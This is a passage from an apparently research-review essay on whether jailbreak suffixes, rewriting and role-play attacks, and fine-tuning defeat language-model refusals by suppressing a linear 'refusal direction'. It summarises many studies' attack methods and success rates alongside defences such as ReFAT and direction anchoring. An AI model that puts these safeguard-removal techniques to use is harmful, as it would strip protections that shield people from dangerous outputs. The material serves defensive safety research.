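The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods on the same base models, with largely the same prompts, and each produced a different direction. Training on written reasoning gave the most distinctive one. In Llama and Qwen models, the gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually from layer to layer after this training, but peaked partway through after the other two methods. The reasoning examples explain the decision before giving it, so their first words are less likely to be a stock refusal. If the first-word explanation is right, we would expect some difference here, although spreading refusal over more layers isn't the same as spreading it over more directions.

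Low dimensionality therefore seems to come at least partly from the training data and methods, and not to be inevitable in neural networks. The same architecture can have a higher stable rank after training on different refusals, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to have several directions that can each cause refusal. Premise 2 of the argument, that a few directions control refusal, may be true of today's models mainly because of how developers have trained them. A stronger test would repeat the chemistry experiment from the start of safety training, using copies of a larger base model trained on the same harmful requests but with refusals that differ only in their openings.

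## Do optimized prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction?

An attacker who has only a chat window can't ablate a direction and must find text that makes the model comply. Premise 4 of the argument is that such text works much as ablation does, by shifting activations away from the refusal direction, and that local linearity makes this shift easy to find. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

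### What text can reach

An attacker who edits activations can move them anywhere, but one who only writes prompts is limited to activations that some text produces. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² ways to add 20 tokens to a request. Each addition produces a single point in the space of activations, so the attacker can reach only a finite number of points this way.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a fixed steering vector to a model's activations almost surely moves them to a point that no prompt can produce. The paper also tests this on three small models, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The algorithm recovered harmful requests from their ordinary activations, but when the researchers steered the activations against the refusal direction, it found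 no match even for the first token. The nearest text was usually the original request, which the model still refused.

They conclude that successful steering isn't evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is fair, but the proof covers only prompts that reproduce the whole activation exactly, and an attacker needs much less. In the earlier three-number example, ablation turned (6, 2, 1) into (1.2, −1.6, 1). Suppose some prompt produced (3, −4, 7) instead. The two results are far apart, but both have a component of 0 along the refusal direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), so a later layer that reads only this component would produce the same output for both.

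The same problem affects an experiment in which Mishra and colleagues put examples of harmful requests being answered before a new harmful request. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered activations than without examples. They infer that the examples and steering work differently inside the model. But they measured distance over the whole activation, so a long prompt could have increased it by changing many other components, even while lowering the refusal component.

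Editing activations does give an attacker far more control than editing text. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) found that an attacker could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output by changing the activations of one token. Per bit of input, though, text was about as powerful. With either method, an attacker needed roughly 16 to 25 bits of input to control each bit of output. Activations give more control because they hold more bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, carries 65,536. This resembles the 2014 argument that an attacker's power grows with the number of inputs.

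If an attacker must choose 20 bits of input to control one bit of output, then choosing 20 tokens, or 340 bits, controls about 17 bits of output, or one token. This estimate is rough, but one token may be enough to avoid a refusal, because whether a model refuses often depends on how its reply begins.

### What the searches optimize

A typical search tries to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A gradient-guided search estimates how changing each token would affect this likelihood, shortlists replacements, and runs the model to see which ones help. The result is often a suffix, a short string of apparent nonsense at the end of the request. A query-based search uses no gradients. For example, a second language model may repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target model's replies. These searches don't aim at the refusal direction, so if the prompts they find suppress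 it, we learn something about the model.

The trial runs are necessary because the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of swapping a whole token. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed to train models against different kinds of attack. For each step of ordinary training, a defence that searches for suffixes took 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes. Two defences that search over continuous values, which can change by any amount, each took 11 forward and 11 backward passes. The suffix search therefore used more than 400 forward passes per backward pass. That ratio is partly a design choice, but the search wouldn't need so many forward passes if the gradient reliably identified the best token.

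### A suffix that draws attention away

Arditi and colleagues studied how one successful optimized suffix changes activations inside Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused, each with the optimized suffix, with random suffixes of the same length, and with no suffix. With a random suffix or none, activations at the end of the prompt aligned strongly with the refusal direction. With the optimized suffix, the alignment was about as weak as it was for harmless requests.

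They then examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. (Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel.) The eight heads normally attended to the harmful request. When the optimized suffix was added, they attended mostly to it and wrote much less along the refusal direction.

A head's output is a weighted average, so this shift in attention could explain the weaker signal. Suppose a head would add 5 to the refusal component if it attended only to the request, and 0 if it attended only to the suffix. If the share of its attention on the request fell from 90% to 20%, the amount it adds would fall from 4.5 to 1.

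The attention weights are nonlinear because they depend on exponentials of the scores that the head gives to each token. Raising one token's score by 3 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 20. The suffix may therefore produce the drop in refusal through one of the least linear parts of the network, even though the drop is along a straight line in the activations.

Arditi and colleagues point out that they studied only one suffix and one model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports the same kind of effect for many suffixes, and the effect is strongest in those that work on many requests. Suppressing much of the information passing from the suffix to the tokens just before the model's reply eliminated the attack, so the attack seems to depend on this route.

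### More attacks and more models

Lin, He and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* that successful attacks in general move a harmful prompt's activations towards those of harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues tested a similar idea with four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks were a gradient-guided suffix search, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm that varies earlier attempts, and a fixed set of human-written templates.

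To measure each attack's effect, researchers took the prompts on which it succeeded and subtracted the average activation without the attack from the average with it. In all three models, the resulting shifts pointed against the refusal direction much more than along a random direction.

This standard is easy to meet because random directions barely overlap in a space this large. A cosine similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance, but 91% of the shift's squared length would still lie in other directions. Some of the averages may also rest on few prompts, since the genetic algorithm succeeded against Llama only about 2% of the time in a separate test of 400 requests.

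Selecting only successful prompts also leaves out whether failed attacks shift activations in the same way. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) included the failures in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tried every suffix on 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 results per model. For each result, they measured the "push", or how much the suffix lowered the refusal component.

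Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often in all four models. With the other measured factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 in the other three. Shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and were associated with more success in two models and less in the other two. The measured factors explained 50% to 69% of the variation in success in three models but only 19% in Llama 3.2 1B.

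Ball and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 by rewarding the search for lowering the refusal component further. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and too strong a reward reduced it to about 1%. The gain was small, so either lowering the refusal component is only part of what makes a suffix work, or it is hard to find tokens that lower it.

### Putting the refusal component back

Yu and colleagues also ran a causal test. They gave the models attack prompts that had already succeeded, but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. Most of the attacks then failed. Damage to the models' general abilities doesn't seem to explain this, since their MMLU scores fell by less than one point.

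The attacks mostly failed once the refusal component was reset to its usual level for harmful requests. This is the best evidence that they depend on a low refusal component. If they had left the component at its usual level, resetting it would have changed little, so they must have lowered it.

The test doesn't show how the prompts lowered the refusal component. A harmless question about cooking also produces a low refusal component, but only because it contains nothing to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that raising the component can make a model refuse such questions too. An attack prompt might similarly prevent the model from detecting harm, or the model might detect the harm and still fail to refuse. Restoring the refusal component would stop both kinds of attack.

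### Is ablation close to the worst case?

Yu and colleagues argue that ablating the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation, the change to the activations that most weakens refusal. This is the closest link between refusal and the 2014 argument, which was about finding the worst small change to an image.

They scored safety by comparing the probability of a refusal with the probability of a compliant reply. For each harmful request, they added a vector of length 1 to the activations and recorded the score, first with 99 random vectors and then with the refusal direction. They ranked all 100 vectors by their effect on safety. Refusal directions taken from some layers ranked close to the worst.

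However, beating 99 random vectors is easy in 4,096 dimensions. If the score is locally linear, the damage from a vector of length 1 is proportional to its cosine similarity with the worst direction. The highest similarity among 99 random vectors is typically about 0.04. A direction with a similarity of 0.1 would therefore nearly always rank first, even though it would do only a tenth as much damage as the worst direction. A better test would use gradients to search for the worst perturbation and compare the refusal direction with it.

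The test also used steps of length 1, while ablation removes the whole component, which may be much longer. The test shows that the refusal direction matters far more than a typical direction, but not that ablation is close to the worst case.

### Attacks that leave different traces

A model's internal signal of harmfulness often remains when an attack suppresses its signal to refuse, which suggests that not every attack works by making harmful requests look harmless. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found optimized suffixes left representations of harmfulness largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but that the harmfulness signal stayed strong under some of them.

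The harmfulness signal can remain strong enough to be useful for detection. A classifier based on this signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that most of the jailbreaks it examined weakened the harmfulness signal. But the size of the drop didn't clearly match how often a jailbreak succeeded, which suggests there are other ways to get past a refusal.

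Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three attacks that succeed in different ways. One asks the model to play an unrestricted character, another has a second language model rewrite the request, and the last hides the request in computer code. In Llama 3.1 8B, they left different traces:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | During the reply |
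|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The role-play result fits premise 4 well, since the model seems to detect the harm but doesn't refuse. With the code attack, the model detects almost no harm in the prompt, so there is little to refuse. Chua and colleagues found that both signals rise somewhat once the original model starts to answer, although they sometimes describe this attack as looking benign throughout.

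The rewriting attack is the hardest to reconcile with premise 4, because the model complies even though its refusal signal is present. Yu and colleagues tested the same attack and found that it shifted activations against the refusal direction. The two results may be compatible, since the attack could leave the signal clearly present but too weak to cause a refusal. The studies may also have measured different things, since Yu and colleagues took their direction at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness.

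The differences between attacks were less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where role-play and rewriting each left both signals at moderate to high levels. Chua and colleagues didn't test gradient-guided suffixes, so their results don't conflict with Ball and colleagues' findings on those suffixes.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) argues more broadly that no single feature marks all successful jailbreaks. Non-linear probes trained to predict success from a prompt's activations transferred to other layers better than linear ones, and the features that predicted success differed between types of attack. This evidence comes from probes, which can detect features that the model doesn't use.

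Optimized suffixes can work by means other than suppressing the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse even when the refusal direction was removed, and some suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to switch to another language or slang.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who can't see inside a closed model may search for a prompt on an open one and hope it transfers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that suffixes found on open models in 2023 also worked on closed models of the time, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. If this happened because models share a linear refusal direction, an edit to one model's activations should transfer as well.

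Gupta and colleagues show why a vector that works on one network generally won't work on another. Two networks can give the same output for every input even if the second stores its activations in a rotated form. A change to the input then affects both equally, but a vector added to the activations doesn't, because the rotation changes which direction affects the output. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best vector against the first network has on average about 1% as much effect on the second, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

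Their experiments mostly fit this. They optimized sets of continuous vectors that are placed before a request and act like words but don't correspond to any real text. These worked on the language model they were made for but rarely on others of the same width, except where the models' internal geometry was closely aligned. Text suffixes optimized on two models that accept images and text worked on up to 100% of requests in some other such models and on none in others. The suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model.

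Transfer can also depend on which model the attacker starts with. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen suffixes did to Llama. When they moved suffixes from Llama to Qwen, a larger push away from Qwen's refusal direction again predicted success. So a suffix can lower the refusal component in both models even though their refusal directions differ, because each model computes its own activations from the same text. This transfer is better explained by the models responding similarly to text than by their sharing a direction.

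### Does linearity help someone who can only type?

A single refusal direction could help such an attacker by giving many different prompts the same target. A suffix, a role-play and a rewritten request can have different effects on the rest of the model's activations and still succeed if each lowers the activation along the refusal direction. If any one of many signals were enough to cause refusal, a prompt would have to lower all of them.

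But a model can remain vulnerable to ablation and still become much harder to attack through text. Yu and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 7B that had been trained, using other researchers' method, to resist continuous changes to its input. The training reduced the success rate of gradient-guided suffixes from 61.4% to 14.9%, while ablating the refusal direction still succeeded 64.4% of the time, down from 92.8%. Mishra and colleagues found a larger gap in a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist changes to its activations. A simple attack on the opening of its reply never succeeded, while steering succeeded for 91% of requests, as judged by the absence of stock refusal phrases.

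There is less evidence that local linearity helps. Gradient-guided searches do use it, but the rewriting attack uses no gradients, and in Yu and colleagues' tests it did slightly better than the suffix search on two of the three original models:

| Model | Gradient-guided suffixes | Rewriting by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% | 38.4% |

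Gradients may save an attacker some work, as they seem to on Gemma, but attackers can often do without them. None of these experiments tested premise 4 directly. A direct test would measure how accurately the gradient predicts the effect of each token swap, then check whether searches need fewer trials on models where the prediction is more accurate.

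## Does fine-tuning remove safeguards because they are linear?

According to premise 4, fine-tuning removes refusal through weight changes that lie in a small subspace, and so exploits the same structure as ablation. If the premise is wrong, something else must explain the low cost of removing refusal by fine-tuning.

### How little data it takes

Researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data, not just on the harmful examples described earlier, could weaken a chat model's refusals. Newer open models are no more resistant. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. Attack success rates were then between 68% and 75% on three sets of harmful requests.

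Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on harmless data alone, using 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals before this fine-tuning lowered both rates to 0%, but the same 100 examples then raised them to 59.6% and 67.5%, respectively.

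Some of this damage was to general ability. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, which is too little to explain its loss of safety.

The effect of harmless data also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues let every weight change in these runs. When they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, Llama's rate was still 2.4% after 100 examples and rose to 44.8% with 5,000. This may explain why Wang, Hu and colleagues found ordinary harmless data nearly safe in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune the same Llama model on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and average harmfulness stayed at the bottom of a 1-to-5 scale.

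All these experiments used open models of modest size. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed refusals from closed models using the companies' own fine-tuning services.

### Damage without a refusal direction

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which goes against the gradient of the loss on the new task:

new weights = old weights − η × task gradient

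Here η is the size of the step. Now define a refusal loss, which is high when the model gives refusals of harmful requests a low probability. For a small step, the change in this loss is its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

change in refusal loss ≈ −η × (refusal gradient · task gradient)

If the gradients of the task loss and the refusal loss have a negative dot product, a step that improves the model at the task also makes it less likely to refuse. For example, gradients of (3, −1) and (−2, 1) have a dot product of −7, so a step of size 0.01 raises the refusal loss by about 0.07.

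This formula doesn't include any direction in the activations, so it applies equally to a model with one refusal direction, a model with 100, and a model that doesn't encode harmfulness linearly. It does assume that the loss is nearly linear in the weights over one small step, but that is true of every smooth function, so it doesn't distinguish refusal from other behaviors.

The earlier model with three possible first words shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that after safety training, the model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I", "Sure" or "Unfortunately" with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. More training on a refusal that begins with "I" would push the activation by (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). Training on a harmful answer that begins with "Sure" would push it by (−0.8, 0.9, −0.1). The dot product of the two pushes is −0.24, so they conflict.

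A harmless example can conflict with refusal too. If the model already begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and with each of the other words 5% of the time, the push is (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05). Its dot product with the push towards refusal is −0.015, one-sixteenth as large as the harmful example's. For the weights that turn the final activation into word scores, the dot product of two gradients is the dot product of the pushes times the dot product of the activations. So the harmless example weakens refusal to the extent that its activation overlaps with the harmful request's. That overlap can come from anything the two requests share, such as both being instructions in English.

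Conflict should be much greater when the model tends to refuse the harmless request, because training then pushes it towards "Sure" as strongly as training on a harmful request would. Wang and colleagues trained three models to answer such harmless requests, then tested them on several sets of harmful ones. The models' average harmfulness scores rose to between 1.9 and 2.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 after training on ordinary harmless data and 3.2 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful data.

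### Limits of the first-order argument

Guo and colleagues tested the role of conflict by ranking Alpaca examples with two published methods and training on the 100 that conflicted least. This reduced the attack success rate for the original Llama from 76.2% to 52.7% with the first method, but only to 66.7% with the second. In the version with the most safety training, the low-conflict examples chosen by the second method did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict measured in advance therefore explains only part of the harm. This is expected, since the formula covers one small step and the gradients change during training.

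There is also a case in which the formula predicts no damage at all. If the refusal loss measures how far a model has departed from its own original behaviour, it is at its minimum when fine-tuning starts, so its gradient is zero. The damage then depends on curvature:

change in refusal loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 1 along a direction with curvature 200, but by only 0.01 along a direction with curvature 2. So if harmless training happened to move the weights along a sharply curved direction, the model could lose its refusals even though the training didn't conflict with them at first.

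Refusals do show some low-dimensional structure. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients of example refusals, and a single direction accounted for 49% of the total, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. These shares correspond to stable ranks of about 2 and just under 4. But refusals tend to repeat the same openings, and on Labunets's account, repetitive targets should produce concentrated gradients. The concentration may therefore reflect how refusals are worded more than where a model stores safety.

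### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the small subspace that premise 4 requires in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their first candidate was the set of directions in which each chat model's weights differed most from its base model's. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they built a second candidate by training base models only on safe replies.

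They then fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace is specific to safety, that part should retain the effect of the harmful training but not of the maths training.

Harmful weight changes were no more concentrated in the candidate subspace than useful ones. The top directions contained about the same share of both as random directions did, but the changes in the top directions affected behaviour more. The table compares keeping the top half of the directions from the chat models' training with keeping a random half. A score of 0% matches the chat model before fine-tuning, and 100% matches the fully fine-tuned model.

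| Model | Maths gain kept (top half / random half) | Rise in harmfulness kept (top half / random half) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% / 43% | 56% / 45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% / 43% | 69% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% / 27% | 49% / 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% / 0% | 44% / 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% / 50% | 52% / 21% |

In all five models the top half preserved more of both effects. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in these directions simply have the most effect, whatever the training is for. That is mostly convincing, although the figures do not rule out a partial link to safety. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 2 7B, the advantage over random directions was about three times as large for harmfulness as for maths. The maths gains were small and the published scores are rounded, so the comparison is rough.

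The figures are stronger evidence against the idea that the subspace is small. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions, between 1% and 13% of the rise in harmfulness remained.

They also tried to use the subspace as a filter. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the weight change that lay in the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness at least as much and reduced maths ability less.

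A safety subspace might still exist elsewhere in the weights. If so, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should change it in opposite ways, so their weight changes should overlap more than those of other pairs. Instead, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with maths fine-tuning. The result for the second candidate was even odder, because safety training overlapped most with maths fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in a model that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained for safety with preference pairs.

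Wang and colleagues report a similar result for one group of attention weights. Early in training, the weight change from their harmless data that damaged safety had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the change from ordinary versions of the same examples, but only 0.14 and 0.30 with the changes from two harmful datasets.

A low-dimensional weight change can still be enough to remove refusal. Asif and Amiri's runs with ten harmful examples used LoRA, so they changed each matrix in only a few directions. But this doesn't show that the model stores refusal in a few directions. Maths skills also improve under LoRA, and people don't conclude from this that a model stores mathematics that way.

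### One direction in the activations, many in the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with the evidence that removing one direction from the activations stops most refusals. Removing it shows that the direction controls refusal in one fixed model, at particular layers and on particular prompts. It doesn't show that the direction is specific to safety or that it survives further training, both of which defences based on a safety subspace assume.

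Both findings would be true of the earlier model with 100 detectors feeding one final axis. Fine-tuning could weaken its refusals by changing the detectors, their connections to the axis, or how later layers read from it. Many of those weights would also serve other functions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report finding no distinct safety subspace in the activations. They compared the main directions in which activations vary for maths prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for the maths prompts.

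This test can miss a refusal direction. Suppose harmful and harmless activations vary along the same nine axes, and on a tenth axis every harmful request has the value +1 and every harmless one −1. Both sets span the same ten dimensions, so their subspaces overlap perfectly, yet the tenth axis separates them without error. The test misses this because subspace overlap ignores the sign of a value, which a difference in means would detect. The weight experiments are therefore much better evidence against premise 4 than the activation experiment is against premise 1.

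### Holding the refusal direction in place

Fine-tuning might still weaken safeguards by moving the refusal direction, even if the weight changes responsible are spread out. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on about 17,000 harmless examples of reasoning and dialogue, and recomputed the refusal direction during training as a difference in means. It drifted steadily away from the original. The drift was fastest during the first pass through the data and was strong in the layers near the output.

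To find out whether the drift mattered, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α × change in the component along the original refusal direction

The constant α sets how strongly training penalizes changes to that component. A strong penalty throughout training hurt performance on the task, so the more successful version applied it only early in training. The table shows average attack success rates on six tests, along with those for SWAT, a rival method that shifts early learning onto parts of the network where changes do less harm to safety.

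| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With early anchoring | With SWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 20% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 34% | 56% |

Anchoring prevented much of the damage and barely lowered reasoning scores. When Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama 2's data, anchoring reduced the rate from 67% to 40%. With the harmless data, combining anchoring with 1,000 safety examples reduced the rate further than anchoring alone, to between 9% and 18% across the three models, though in Llama 2 the safety examples alone reduced it to 35%.

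The evidence supports a weaker claim than Du and colleagues' conclusion that drift is a major cause of the lost safety. A penalty on one component also limits how far the activations can move in general, and any restraint on early learning might protect refusal. SWAT's better result on Llama 3 suggests that the refusal direction doesn't have to be held in place. Drift also isn't necessarily harmful, because the model can refuse as reliably as before if the later layers that use the refusal direction change to match.

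Asif and Amiri studied a cone of refusal directions instead of a single direction. During training on ten harmful examples, activations on harmful requests extended less and less into the original cone, the cone moved, and the attack success rate rose along with both changes. Their defence keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small edits to its activations, penalising any part of an edit that lies inside the cone. With this defence, attack success rates stayed at or below 3%, but Llama's accuracy on mathematical word problems was 67%, compared with 76% after ordinary LoRA training.

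The protection looks less complete in their measurements of average harmfulness, which was still between 1.9 and 2.5, apparently on the usual scale from 1 to 5. That is surprisingly high if at least 97% of the replies were refusals.

Both defences also need the cooperation of whoever does the training. A company that sells fine-tuning could apply the penalty to its customers' jobs, and a well-meaning developer could use it to avoid removing safeguards by accident, but an attacker with open weights would leave it out.

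### A refusal signal that loses at the end

Fine-tuning on harmless examples may leave much of the mechanism for refusal intact. Guo and colleagues read the activations at every layer of their heavily safety-trained Llama model as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of typical refusal words and typical agreeing words. Before fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the refusal words overtook the agreeing words in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the agreeing words' scores rose earlier and higher.

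Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the gap between the best refusal word and the best agreeing word. They infer that the behaviour changes in the final layer.

The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copying the final layer's activation would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. After that layer, a model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores, so copying the activation nearly copies the answer. Copies at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. The damaged model's later layers could evidently turn an activation from the undamaged model back into agreement, perhaps with help from earlier tokens, which the experiment left unchanged.

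Guo and colleagues also found that curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. They think harmless training breaks safety through this weak point, but the rise could equally be a result of the break. Their estimate of curvature uses squared gradients, and the gradient for a refusal grows as refusals become less likely. In the three-word model, if the probabilities change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the squared length of the push towards "I" rises 19-fold. This doesn't explain why curvature fell in the middle layers, so the location of the rise may still be meaningful.

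A few safety examples reversed the damage. Ten brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the most heavily safety-trained Llama. The apology result is weak evidence that safety training survived, because base models also tend to complete a refusal once it has begun. The ten-example recovery is stronger evidence, because ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful.

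If harmless fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place and a stronger tendency to agree overrides it, then it works differently from ablation, which deletes the signal. Asif and Amiri found that activations move away from the refusal cone, which looks more like ablation, but they used harmful examples. Harmful and harmless data may weaken safeguards in different ways. The studies also measured different things, and the scores of refusal words don't necessarily track the component along a refusal direction.

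### Models that resist ablation but not fine-tuning

A more direct way to test whether linearity is the cause is to fine-tune models whose refusal direction is harder to exploit. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, did this with Llama-3.2 1B. They compared an undefended version with seven defended ones, including one with their own defense, which makes harmful and harmless activations harder to separate along the refusal direction. They scored each version's harmfulness from 0 to 1 after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and, separately, after the most effective of several weight edits that remove refusal directions.

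The defences differed widely against weight edits but little against harmful fine-tuning. After the worst weight edit, the undefended model scored 0.832 and the defended models scored between 0.004 and 0.701, although the one at 0.004 had begun to refuse everything. After harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model scored 0.727 and the defended models scored between 0.705 and 0.790, all within 0.07 of the undefended model. Four of the seven defences were worse than no defence. Brugere and colleagues' own method reduced the score from 0.832 to 0.146 against weight edits, but only from 0.727 to 0.717 against fine-tuning.

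Resistance to the weight edits didn't carry over to fine-tuning. The two defended models with the lowest scores after the weight edits were both more harmful than the undefended model after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed safeguards easily because it exploits the refusal direction, making that direction less useful should have made fine-tuning harder. In this experiment it made no visible difference, which counts against the fine-tuning half of premise 4 and against premise 5, that a safeguard without this structure would be much harder for attackers to defeat.

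The result comes from one small model and three training runs per defence, and the defended models may still encode refusal linearly along directions that these edits missed. The 100 training steps may also be far more than an attacker needs, since Asif and Amiri undid most refusals in larger models with only ten examples. A defence that raised the number of steps required from 5 to 50 would still look useless at 100.

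## Does spreading or hiding the refusal signal protect it?

If refusal is easy to remove because a few directions control it, then spreading it over more directions or making its direction harder to find should make it harder to remove. Some defences try to do this, and their results bear on premise 5, that a safeguard without this structure would be much harder for attackers to defeat. But these defences usually also involve extra safety training, which might help by itself, so experiments that control for the extra training are the most informative.

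### Longer refusals

The simplest defence changes only the wording of refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) reasoned that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal that ablation removes. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and explains why helping would be wrong. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Then they computed new refusal directions for each fine-tuned model and removed the one that mattered most.

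| Model | Original model: refusals before → after ablation | Trained on longer refusals: before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% |

Ablation also damaged other abilities more in two of the fine-tuned models than in the original models. The fine-tuned Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8% and the smaller fine-tuned Qwen's from 59.6% to 54.4%, while the original models lost at most 1.6 points. The larger fine-tuned Qwen lost only half a point.

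Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions. That would fit Labunets's account of refusal openings, since an overview of phishing and an overview of explosives begin with different words. But timing could also explain the result. A model trained this way writes a paragraph before it declines, while the attacker measures activations on the prompt, when the model is about to write the overview. The signal to decline might still lie along one direction that appears later. Measuring activations just before the sentence that declines would help settle this.

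The experiment also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals. Extra refusal training can by itself make ablation much less successful. When Yu and colleagues trained three models on more ordinary refusals, ablation's success rate roughly halved in Gemma 7B, though it hardly changed in Llama 3 8B.

### Refusing without the direction

Yu and colleagues used those ordinary refusals as the control for ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), a method they based on their analysis of attack prompts. For a random share of the harmful requests in the training data, ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. Training keeps moving the direction, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

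| Model | Ablation success, original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column accounts for the extra training, so the rest of the improvement must come from removing the direction during training. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. ReFAT also lowered the success rate of most prompt attacks. For example, attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt succeeded against Llama 11.5% of the time, down from 29.9%.

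Under ablation, the ReFAT-trained Llama sometimes opened with a chatty remark and then declined, while the original model opened in a similar tone and answered. In these examples, ablation still affected how the ReFAT-trained model began its reply but no longer determined whether it helped.

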